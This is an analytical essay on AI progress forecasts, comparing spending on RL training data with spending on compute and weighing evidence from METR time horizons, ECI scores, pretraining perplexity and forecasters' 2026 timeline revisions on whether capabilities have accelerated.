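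The article also describes one of the few public results linking such a purchase to a gain in capability. Mercor further trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5 on 1,928 tasks written by Mercor's specialists. On a separate set of 480 tasks, the model's success rate on the first attempt rose from 16% to 27%. At the usual price of $200 to $2,000 per task, the training set would have cost about $400,000 to $4 million. That is very little for such an improvement, but Mercor was reporting on its own product, and the result covers only one benchmark.

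### What labs have committed or forecast

Commitments for data are small and short compared with those for compute. Barber and Denain report that contracts with suppliers of reinforcement learning environments are often worth six or seven figures per quarter. Compute contracts run for years, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the compute commitments in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) at roughly $800 billion.

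Company accounts rarely show data as a separate cost. Epoch AI broke down the spending of two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, using documents they published before listing their shares in January 2026. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent $142 million on compute for research and development, and $86 million on everything other than compute and staff. Z.ai spent $183 million and $48 million on the same categories in the first half of that year. The smaller amounts presumably include any data the labs bought, along with marketing, offices and other costs. Even if all of that money had gone on data, it would have equaled 61% of MiniMax's spending on research compute and 26% of Z.ai's.

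The same breakdown puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.9 billion on staff and all other non-compute costs. A billion dollars for environments would have been a large item in that budget, about a quarter of the spending on research compute.

PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* says that OpenAI forecast spending $500 million on training data in one year and $200 million the next. Ho writes that both OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs, including environments. These figures may cover different things, since a budget for acquiring text need not include payments to experts. Still, OpenAI's forecast is a reason not to assume that labs always plan to spend more on data.

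### What a billion dollars would buy

At $1,000 per task, $1 billion buys a million tasks. That is more than 12 times the number in DeepSeek-R1's RL set, which had about 80,000 reasoning problems, and the new tasks would probably be much harder. Most of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave prices between $200 and $2,000, so $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. Some complex programming tasks cost $20,000, but these are rare.

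The environment itself may cost extra. A simple copy of a website sells for about $20,000, while one interviewee mentioned $300,000 for a good copy of a complicated product such as the messaging program Slack. If 300 tasks share the Slack copy, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each. Labs also pay four or five times as much for exclusive use. If the price of $1,000 per task is for non-exclusive tasks, $1 billion would buy only 200,000 to 250,000 exclusive ones.

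A lab then has to pay for the compute to train on the tasks. Erdil and colleagues arrive at their estimate of $2,400 per task as follows:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens = $7.50 per rollout

$7.50 × 64 rollouts = $480 per training run

$480 × 5 runs = $2,400 over the task's lifetime

At that rate, training on a million tasks would take $2.4 billion of compute, well over twice what the tasks cost. A lab that bought a $200 task instead of a $1,000 one would save $800, but if the cheaper task were useless and the lab didn't notice, it would waste $2,400 of compute training on it.

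In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates a much lower cost of $10 to $1,000 per task, assuming 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each. In the comments, he explained that labs also train on many shorter tasks, and that the $15 price xAI charged customers for Grok 4 could easily be three times a lab's compute cost. Dividing $2,400 by three gives $800. Using 16 rollouts per group, as DeepSeek did, lowers that to $200.

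Erdil and colleagues deliberately use the customer price, because a lab that trains on its chips can't also sell their use to customers. That makes sense if customers would buy all the compute a lab can offer. The 2026 market has been closer to that situation, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes tight compute supply and a rise of about 30% in the price of chip time. If a lab has chips to spare, the lower figure is more appropriate.

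The choice between these estimates can reverse the conclusion about cheap tasks. Suppose a lab can buy $1,000 tasks, of which 90% are sound, or $200 tasks, of which only half are. With $2,400 of compute for every task, the cost per sound task is

($1,000 + $2,400) / 0.9 ≈ $3,800 for the expensive tasks

($200 + $2,400) / 0.5 = $5,200 for the cheap ones

With only $100 of compute per task, the same calculation gives about $1,200 and $600, so the cheap tasks are better value. A lab can also reduce the waste by trying out tasks first and discarding any that no rollout passes, though this won't catch a grader that passes wrong answers. Greenblatt agrees that his estimate and the higher one are closer for the hardest programming tasks. The argument for paying more is therefore strongest for the long, difficult tasks that labs increasingly want.

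### Data spending beside compute spending

Compute costs far more than data. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic's compute spending reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. These totals include the cost of running models for customers. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* puts the cost of training alone at over $9 billion in 2025 and up to $19 billion in 2026. A billion dollars for environments would be about 5% of that $19 billion.

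Mercor's June pace, Handshake's latest figure and the 2025 revenues of Surge and Scale add up to about $5 billion a year, a tenth of what OpenAI alone planned to spend on compute in 2026. The sum is very rough, because the dates differ and some customers aren't AI labs. It also leaves out smaller suppliers and the labs' own data teams.

Labs might pay high prices for good data, even while compute takes most of their money, because a small data budget can have a large effect. In the podcast's experiments, better data made training about 1.5 times as efficient each year. If OpenAI achieved the same on $19 billion of training compute, the gain would be worth about $9.5 billion of extra compute, several times what it probably spends on environments. This calculation is only an illustration, because the gain in those experiments came from better selection of free web text, and nobody has published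 a similar measurement for purchased tasks.

The growth of spending matters more to a forecaster than its level. Millidge guessed that spending on data was rising about as fast as spending on compute, perhaps 3- or 4-fold a year. Mercor's figures roughly support this. If the company reaches its revenue target for December, its annualised revenue will have grown about 2.8-fold during 2026, while OpenAI's compute spending was due to triple. So labs don't seem to have shifted their budgets sharply towards data. A jump in capability from data spending would require either a much faster increase in spending or a sudden improvement in what the money buys.

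Compute spending is also planned further ahead. OpenAI projects training costs of nearly $440 billion by the end of the decade, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. To keep data spending at 5% of that, a lab would need to find about $22 billion worth of useful data.

### Why money may not become capability quickly

Suppliers struggle to turn larger budgets into more good tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that the company's revenue was limited only by how hard it was to make more tasks at the quality customers required. In such a market, a sudden increase in spending may raise prices before it raises output.

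Good supervisors seem to be scarcer than experts, and a researcher at one of the newer labs said they were hard to find. Task writers need to know the profession, but they also need long experience with the latest models to tell what those models still get wrong. Another interviewee thought the best candidates were people who had created benchmarks that other researchers use. There can't be many of them, and a lab can't train more in a few weeks.

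Greenblatt expects labs to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on RL compute, partly for this reason. Labs have an established process for buying more compute but not for buying more environments. They are also building more environments themselves, which avoids suppliers' profit margins and keeps their training priorities secret. Doing so could eventually improve quality, but a new internal team has to recruit the same scarce people.

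Relying on a few outside suppliers also carries risks. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reports that Mercor lost Meta as a customer after a security breach. Buying Deeptune, a startup that builds reinforcement learning environments, gave Mercor more capacity to build them, but it brought in an existing team and so added no new experts to the industry.

Tasks also lose their value as models improve. Labs drop tasks that have become too easy, which happens sooner with a stronger model. If a $1,000 task lasts for five training runs, it costs $200 per run. If it becomes too easy after two, it costs $500 per run. Labs therefore spend part of each year's data budget replacing outdated tasks. Greenblatt thinks know-how loses value too, because methods for making good data are less likely than other algorithmic advances to remain useful for models several years later.

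## The view that these advances only keep progress on trend

Labs have to keep replacing outdated tasks to maintain their pace. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argued more broadly in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (September 2025) that better RL environments would drive a substantial part of progress over the next year or two, but probably wouldn't lift it above the existing trend.

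### How large advances produce a smooth trend

Greenblatt thinks AI's steady trends are the sum of many hard-won advances, each of which looks to the people working on it big enough to break the trend. Without those advances, progress would have slowed. Anyone who extends the trend has therefore already assumed that more of them will come, and adding extra progress for better reinforcement learning environments would count those advances twice. He suspects that better environments had already produced a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025.

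He estimates that a 4-fold gain in effective compute is only around half a year of progress. (The figures from Ho and colleagues give about five months.) At his pace, effective compute grows about 16-fold a year. If larger training runs supply a 4-fold gain, better software has to supply the other 4-fold. A discovery that doubled the efficiency of training would be worth only about three months of progress, and labs would need two like it every year to stay on trend.

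On this view, progress normally comes with a supply of promising ideas, and a shortage would suggest a slowdown. Labs have kept finding new ideas because their effort has grown exponentially. Greenblatt accepts that the trend may not continue. Advances could dwindle, a big enough breakthrough could break the trend, or the apparently exponential curve could turn out to flatten or steepen. He also stresses that the trend is fast. Extending it from September 2025, he expected AI systems to complete half of month-long software tasks within three years, if the tasks were self-contained and easy to check.

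He counts perhaps two massive breaks in about 20 years. The first was deep learning at a substantial scale, which began with AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. The second, which he marks with a question mark, was scaling up pretraining, which began with OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018. He doesn't count reasoning models and the expansion of RL as a third.

Two breaks in 20 years suggest a rate of one per decade, though Greenblatt would also accept one every 7 or every 20 years. If breaks arrive at random, the chance of at least one in the next two years is

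1 − e^(−2/10) ≈ 18%

or between 10% and 25% at his other rates. That is too high to ignore, and he gives it as one reason why he doesn't rule out the full automation of AI research within a few years. But two events are very little data, and whether GPT-1 counts as one of them is a matter of judgment. Both breaks also needed new hardware or much more of it, so they are poor precedents for a jump from better environments alone.

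### Objections and replies

People who expect a jump could object that labs had hardly begun to improve their environments by 2025, so the trend can't yet include the benefit. Greenblatt replies that labs constantly move effort between projects. If they now put far more effort into environments, they will take it from work that was nearly as useful, and the overall pace will stay about the same. He concedes that progress would exceed the trend if good environments were both mostly unused and a much better use of resources than anything else, but he considers that a very specific hypothesis with little public evidence.

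His reply assumes that labs allocate their effort fairly well, which may not be true. A lab short of the right people could know that environments were its best investment and still underinvest in them for a year or two. When it caught up, progress would be faster than usual for a while.

Another objection is that labs have been botching their largest training runs and will improve quickly once they stop making these mistakes. Greenblatt agrees that they make many. A lab gets only one or a few attempts at its maximum scale, often on a new cluster of chips, and by the time it has learned to train well at that scale, it is preparing a larger run. He therefore expects the level of waste to stay fairly constant, and the existing trend already reflects that waste.

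Even if the waste were temporary, he doubts that fixing it would raise effective compute more than 4-fold. A lab losing more than three-quarters of its compute to mistakes at the largest scale could train at a quarter of that scale, where its methods worked, until it fixed them. Recovering the full 4-fold loss at once would put a lab about half a year ahead. That lead would matter commercially, but it is close to the margin of error on METR's estimate for a single model.

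There were also rumours of a secret advance in verification, the checking of answers that no simple program can grade. In July 2025 an OpenAI model had scored at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants write proofs in ordinary language. Greenblatt guessed that the advance was real but worth less than three months of progress in software engineering. Better checking of proofs might help a model learn to write clean, readable code, but programs can already test whether code works. Google DeepMind had done about as well at the Olympiad, probably without the same advance, and OpenAI had an incentive to exaggerate the advance's importance.

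He gave a similar answer to the idea that AI systems would soon build good environments themselves. He expected their contribution to grow gradually rather than suddenly.

### Whether the argument can be wrong

Greenblatt claims specifically that better environments won't cause a jump, and expects more generally that progress will stay fairly steady. Evidence against one of these views isn't necessarily evidence against the other.

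The clearest evidence against the narrow claim would be a lab greatly improving its environments, changing little else, and then staying well above the trend for several releases. Labs don't publish enough for outsiders to recognise such a case. Alibaba's account of Qwen3.5 comes closest, but the company did not isolate the effect of the environments.

The general expectation is easier to test, provided everyone agrees on the trend. In August 2025 Greenblatt estimated that METR's time horizon had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Over a year, these rates multiply the horizon by 3.3, 3.9 and 6.5. A fivefold rise would be well above the historical trend but well below the 2025 one, so a forecaster who chose the trend afterwards could call almost any plausible year "on trend".

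Refitting the trend line can also make the claim that progress is on trend impossible to disprove. After a run of surprisingly good models, a forecaster should shorten the estimated doubling time, because the new data are relevant to what comes next. But the new line will pass close to the models that caused the surprise, so it can't show whether they were on trend. A fair test compares new models with the old line, and the forecaster has to choose the measure, the line and the size of a meaningful gap in advance.

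Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 320 minutes. Over that period, the horizon would have grown to about 7 hours at the historical rate and about 8 hours at the 2025 rate. METR's estimate of about 12 hours was well above both figures, but its 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours included them. A gap of two doublings that persisted over several releases would be much stronger evidence of a departure from the trend.

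Greenblatt has made some predictions that could be proved wrong. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he expected that by early 2027 AI might make research engineering at the leading labs about twice as fast. He also expected it to succeed more often than not at tasks that would take one of a lab's own engineers a full day without much background on the task. Much greater acceleration by that date would show that he had underestimated the pace, even if a trend line drawn afterwards fit the data.

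### Revisions in early 2026

Several prominent forecasters decided in early 2026 that they had been too cautious. They included Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

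| Forecaster | Forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 | About 15% | A little under 30% |
| Kokotajlo | Median date for an automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | Median date for an automated coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |
| Cotra | Longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours | Over 100 hours |

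Greenblatt's revision roughly reversed one from August 2025, when GPT-5 led him to halve his probability of full automation in under three years. He explained the new figure in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering). Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both exceeded his expectations. He gave this little weight, because some models are bound to be better than expected, but then Opus 4.6 was better than he expected too. He had also seen AI agents complete easily checked programming projects that would take a person months or years.

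His other reasons concerned the rest of 2026, when he expected labs to use much more training compute, probably mostly for pretraining, and to get large returns from it. He also thought fairly simple improvements in scaffolding, the software that organises a model's work on a long task, would make existing models much more useful. He had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025, but now expected it to be much faster.

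He raised his estimate of what RL can achieve, but he did not credit the surprise to better environments in particular. He also had contrary evidence, since the models' judgment in less clear-cut cases seemed to be improving much more slowly than their ability to act as agents. He warned that his numbers were unstable, as he had moved back towards later dates in the week before he published them.

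The AI Futures Project relied more directly on trend lines. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* lists a new version of METR's task set, results from several new models, and a new estimate of how fast the time horizon was doubling. The forecasters, Kokotajlo and Lifland, had both used a doubling time of 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now used 4 months and Lifland 4.5. If ten doublings remained before an automated coder, Kokotajlo's change would shorten the wait from 55 months to 40.

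Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate. His revision therefore came partly from faster measured progress and partly from a judgment about how much capability the job requires. Lifland used nearly the same doubling time but arrived at a date two years later than Kokotajlo's. In a reply on the AI Futures Project blog, he guessed that much of the remaining difference came from intuition about where progress in coding agents was leading.

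Cotra based her January forecast on the long-run trend, which implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 hours in case the trend had sped up, with an 80th percentile of about 40. The next month, Opus 4.6 was estimated to have a horizon of 12 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, published on Planned Obsolescence, she explains that she didn't take this number literally. But Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months.

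Cotra's new forecast of more than 100 hours by the end of December is higher than the 2025 trend implies. Starting from 12 hours in February, the 2025 rate leads to about 57 hours by then. To pass 100, the horizon would have to double roughly every 3.3 months. Cotra expected this faster growth because people usually divide a project of several months into smaller pieces, so an agent that can reliably do two weeks of work may be able to manage much longer projects by handing out the pieces. Neither of her forecasts is easy to score, because METR's original tasks can't reliably measure horizons that long.

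She kept her 10% probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. She still thought full automation was much more likely in three or five years, but wrote that she could no longer see "any solid trend" that ruled it out in the near term.

### Revisions since the summer

In August the AI Futures Project hardly changed its dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two methods that don't depend on time horizons, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The uplift method assumes that the amount above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, its doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20, so the time remaining was

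log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gave a date of about May 2028, close to his April median. The revenue and time-horizon methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found reassuring. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same person guessed the inputs to all three methods, and the group acknowledged that it might have unconsciously favoured its existing views.

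Under *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader asked whether OpenAI's new Astra model had influenced the forecast. The reply was that it had not, because the forecast already allowed for a series of increasingly powerful models every few months. This applies Greenblatt's argument to a single release. The argument is reasonable as long as some other result could change the forecast, and another result did change it within three months.

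On November 5, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues drastically revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) and named this report as the biggest single reason. Unless somebody deliberately slowed development, they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027, by which they mean that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

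The forecasters took METR's findings to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. They openly said that the model had failed a fair test, but couldn't settle on an explanation.

To get new dates, they kept only the model's simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027. Few simulations matched, so that date depends on unusual results from a model that had just been wrong. A simpler calculation extended the recent pace with no further acceleration and gave July or September 2027. Another, based on the speed-ups lab employees report, gave mid-2028.

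Cotra called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She estimated that AI would have to make Anthropic's researchers about 10 times as fast to double the company's overall progress, and warned that the acceleration could compound. If she is right, Greenblatt's condition for shortening his own timelines has also been met. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a post of his whose title says he would "radically shorten" them if Anthropic's Mythos model really made its employees 4 times as productive. In an April survey, employees had reported about a 4-fold speed-up in coding, but Greenblatt privately estimated a 1.7-fold speed-up for AI research work as a whole.

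The November revisions don't independently confirm one another, because they rest largely on the same report about one company, Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Cotra works at METR, though she took no part in the assessment, and she discussed her post with Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland. If METR is right, Greenblatt's general expectation of steady progress was wrong, at least for Anthropic. His narrow claim about environments could still be correct, because METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI systems helping with research.

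## Whether progress sped up after 2024, and why

The speed-up that began in 2024 shows up across the whole industry, whereas METR's later November finding concerns one company over a few months. The 2024 speed-up is therefore the best recent precedent for the jumps forecasters argue about. Within about two years, labs expanded RL, let models use far more compute on each answer and trained some much larger models. The cause matters because these changes have different limits. For example, a lab pays for training once, but it pays for longer answers every time someone uses the model.

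### Evidence of a speed-up

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale), and two indexes, one built from several mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine learning problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, y = a + bt, which means constant progress. The most extreme was a hyperbola, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which rises to infinity at the date t₀. Another used two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models.

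A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch judged the curves by their predictions. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far the curve's predictions were from the scores of later models, mainly those released in the next six months. Then it added the next model to the data and repeated this.

The pair of lines predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started at a higher level than the others and then improved about 2 to 3 times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the study is good evidence that progress sped up, but it can't show whether the pace is still increasing.

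WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line predicting best. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent RL hasn't concentrated on that kind of work. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

The three measures that show faster progress all rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where labs have worked hardest and a program can check the answers. This makes them less independent than they look, and they could all exaggerate the same narrow improvement.

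Later ECI results fit the two-line trend well. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 that September, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. The rate was 14.8 points a year between the first two models and 14.9 between the last two. So on this measure, the faster pace continued but didn't increase further, at least up to the summer of 2026.

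The initial jump was also large. The best non-reasoning model released in September 2024 scored 132.7, about 4 points below o1-mini. At 6 points a year, closing that gap would have taken about eight months.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the ECI's speed-up to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and put the increase in pace at 90%. This seems to count against reasoning models as the cause. But if the analysis fitted a continuous line with one bend, it couldn't represent a sudden step, and the bend would have to come early to make up for it. A line rising at 14 points a year that starts 4 points above one rising at 6 would have crossed it half a year earlier:

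4 / (14 − 6) = 0.5 years

That puts the crossing in March 2024, close to Epoch's date. Labs may also have been using more RL before they released anything called a reasoning model.

### METR's revised doubling times

Time horizons also grew faster, though the size of the speedup depends on the tasks used to measure it. When METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with a larger task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

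| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× and 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6× and 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10× and 17× |

(The new figure for the whole period uses old estimates for the three oldest models.)

AI progress appeared to speed up in January because METR had changed how it measures progress, mostly by changing the mix of tasks. The new tasks lowered the time horizon of the original GPT-4 from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and raised GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214. Those two changes alone shorten the average doubling time between the two models from 187 days to 148. The 95% intervals for the old and new estimates of the doubling time since 2023 also overlap, at 129 to 211 days and 107 to 161. Still, both task sets give a much shorter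 doubling time for recent models than for the whole period, so the speed-up doesn't depend on the revision.

The website Globaia gives METR's highest time horizon as roughly 17 hours, in April 2026. That is above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements, so the figure is hard to use. If it is accurate, horizons have doubled about every 80 to 90 days since Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025, in line with the rate since 2024.

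METR has since built its own capability index, the MCI. METR's researchers see no break in 2026 in either the MCI or the ECI, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Revenue is a check that doesn't depend on benchmarks, but it can also mislead. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and has grown at an annual rate of 8-fold so far in 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year throughout and Anthropic about 10-fold, so growth in the total would have sped up as Anthropic's share of it rose, even if neither company's growth rate had changed.

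### The dispute over inference scaling

Reasoning models write more than older models before they answer, sometimes many times as much. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies AI, argued in 2025 that this extra writing, a form of inference scaling, accounted for most of the recent gains. On mathematics and science questions, he compared models from just before and just after reasoning training was introduced. The newer model was only somewhat better than the older one when it kept its answers short, and most of the improvement came when it could write at length.

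If Ord is right, the fast pace should be temporary. A company can make a model think ten times as long once or twice, but each further tenfold increase multiplies the price of every answer. Progress would return to roughly its earlier rate when customers would no longer pay.

Ryan Greenblatt replied that the cost per task can rise either because the model spends more on the same task or because it does a bigger one. Suppose an agent spends $1 on a job for which a person would charge $100, and a year later a newer agent spends $8 on a job for which a person would charge $800. The cost per task has risen eightfold, but the agent still costs 1% as much as the person. Only a rise in that percentage would mean that the developer was buying performance at a price customers will eventually refuse to pay.

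Anders Cairns Woodruff takes the same side in *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable*. 80,000 Hours lists it as a source for its July 2026 review of the evidence, which has a section titled "Inference scaling wasn't as big as believed".

Ord and Greenblatt were partly discussing different things. Ord's evidence is about the first step to reasoning models, on questions of a fixed size, while Greenblatt's reply is about agents that take on increasingly long tasks. Longer answers could have produced much of the step in 2024 without producing most of the rise since.

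The credit is also hard to divide because equally correct calculations can split it differently, depending on which change they count first. Suppose an older model scores 40% however much it writes, while a model with RL training scores 45% with short answers and 70% with long ones. If we count RL first, it gets credit for 5 points and longer answers get 25. If we count longer answers first, they get nothing, because the older model can't use them, and RL gets all 30. RL taught the model to use the extra writing, so most of the gain required both changes.

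METR's researchers similarly suggest, in a December 5 research note described by Techkoll, that models differ in how well they use additional output, separately from how good the underlying pretrained model is. Progress in that skill would raise scores on the ECI and MCI, since both let models write as much as is useful. The note presents a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

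A forecaster would be wrong to attribute all the gains from longer answers to extra spending on running the model. The gains that are affordable to run are better evidence of what training can still do.

### GPT-5 and the perplexity figures

GPT-5 is the clearest case of a lab getting more capability without a larger pretraining run. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about five months earlier. OpenAI probably did this because it could get larger gains, sooner, by post-training a smaller model than by doing the same post-training on a model as large as GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and GPT-5 scored 150.0.

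The 12-point gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would have taken two years to close at the old pace. But GPT-4.5 was not the best model of its day, and OpenAI's o3 had already reached 147.1 in April 2025. GPT-5 scored about 3 points higher than o3 just under four months later, a gain slightly below the trend for reasoning models. GPT-5 is therefore evidence that post-training could sustain the faster pace, but not that it could exceed it.

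Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 make the comparison more exact. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released OpenAI's measurements of how well its pretrained models predict text they haven't seen. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity and loss express the same quantity:

perplexity = e^loss

A lower pretraining loss means better prediction. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the company's own curve and pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on RL. Any gain in capability without a change in loss must therefore come from something after pretraining, which makes loss useful for separating causes.

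oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists four of the OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. Even if better pretraining caused that whole rise, o3's 0.002 reduction in loss from GPT-4o would account for less than 1 point at the same rate. But o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, so nearly all of its gain must have come after pretraining.

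In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits much of the improvement to RL. The figures alone can't establish that because o3, unlike GPT-4o, also writes at length before it answers. All the figures in the table are also consistent with Ord's view.

Anthropic's Sonnet models are slightly more informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update (often called 3.6) and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140. The first two don't do extended reasoning, so the 3-point gain between them probably came from better post-training. That gain took four months, a pace of about 9 points a year. But this comparison covers only one pair of models, and the margin of error on such scores is several points.

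The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that OpenAI's pretraining had hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar loss, but Epoch scores them at 137.6 and 158.7, a difference of 21 points in 14 months. At OpenAI, then, larger or better pretrained models explain very little of the speed-up that began in 2024.

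Other developers seem to have relied on pretraining more. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the perplexity of the pretrained models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov then fitted an equation of this form:

ECI score = a − b × log-perplexity + d × release date

The last term gives the yearly gain among models with equally good pretraining. This was 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. About half of the progress therefore came from something other than better prediction. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or other material.

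Every model in the sample was already a reasoning model, so the 52% doesn't include the initial step to reasoning models in 2024. The date term also combines the effects of RL, longer answers and distillation from stronger models. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, at first looked like a jump in capability. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year on the company's index, and Anthropic placed Mythos about 5.8 points above that trend. 80,000 Hours describes this as six months of progress in three months.

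Over the next two months, the pace seemed to return to normal. Anthropic kept improving Mythos Preview and then announced its successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which were about as far ahead of it as expected at the old rate. Anthropic's staff used Mythos in their research during that time. Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model released in April, was only about 1 point above the old trend line.

A one-off gain from model size would explain this pattern. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic trained Mythos from scratch as its largest model yet, and repeats a rumour that it has about five times as many parameters as the previous Opus models. Anthropic hasn't confirmed any figure.

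The rumoured size is at least about right for the jump. By the conversion from Ho and colleagues, ten times the effective compute adds 0.39 points on their original scale, or roughly 9 points on the published ECI. Five times the parameters trained on the same amount of text would take five times the compute, which gives

9 × log₁₀(5) ≈ 6 points

Anthropic measured 5.8. The match is partly luck, since the old trend already included some growth in compute and a larger model would normally train on more text. But the match shows that the jump didn't require a new method. If this explanation is right, labs will produce similar jumps whenever they can afford a much larger model, with ordinary progress in between.

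Mythos was also a bigger jump for Anthropic than for the industry. Anthropic's best public model was slightly behind OpenAI's on the ECI in February 2026. When Fable 5 took the record in June, it beat GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, by less than 1 point.

Newer evidence weakens the idea that Anthropic simply returned to its earlier rate of progress. METR had access to unreleased models for its November assessment, and its trend line for Anthropic's scores rises about 29 points a year, roughly twice the earlier pace. Globaia notes that this is higher than Anthropic's own published figure mainly because it includes those newer models.

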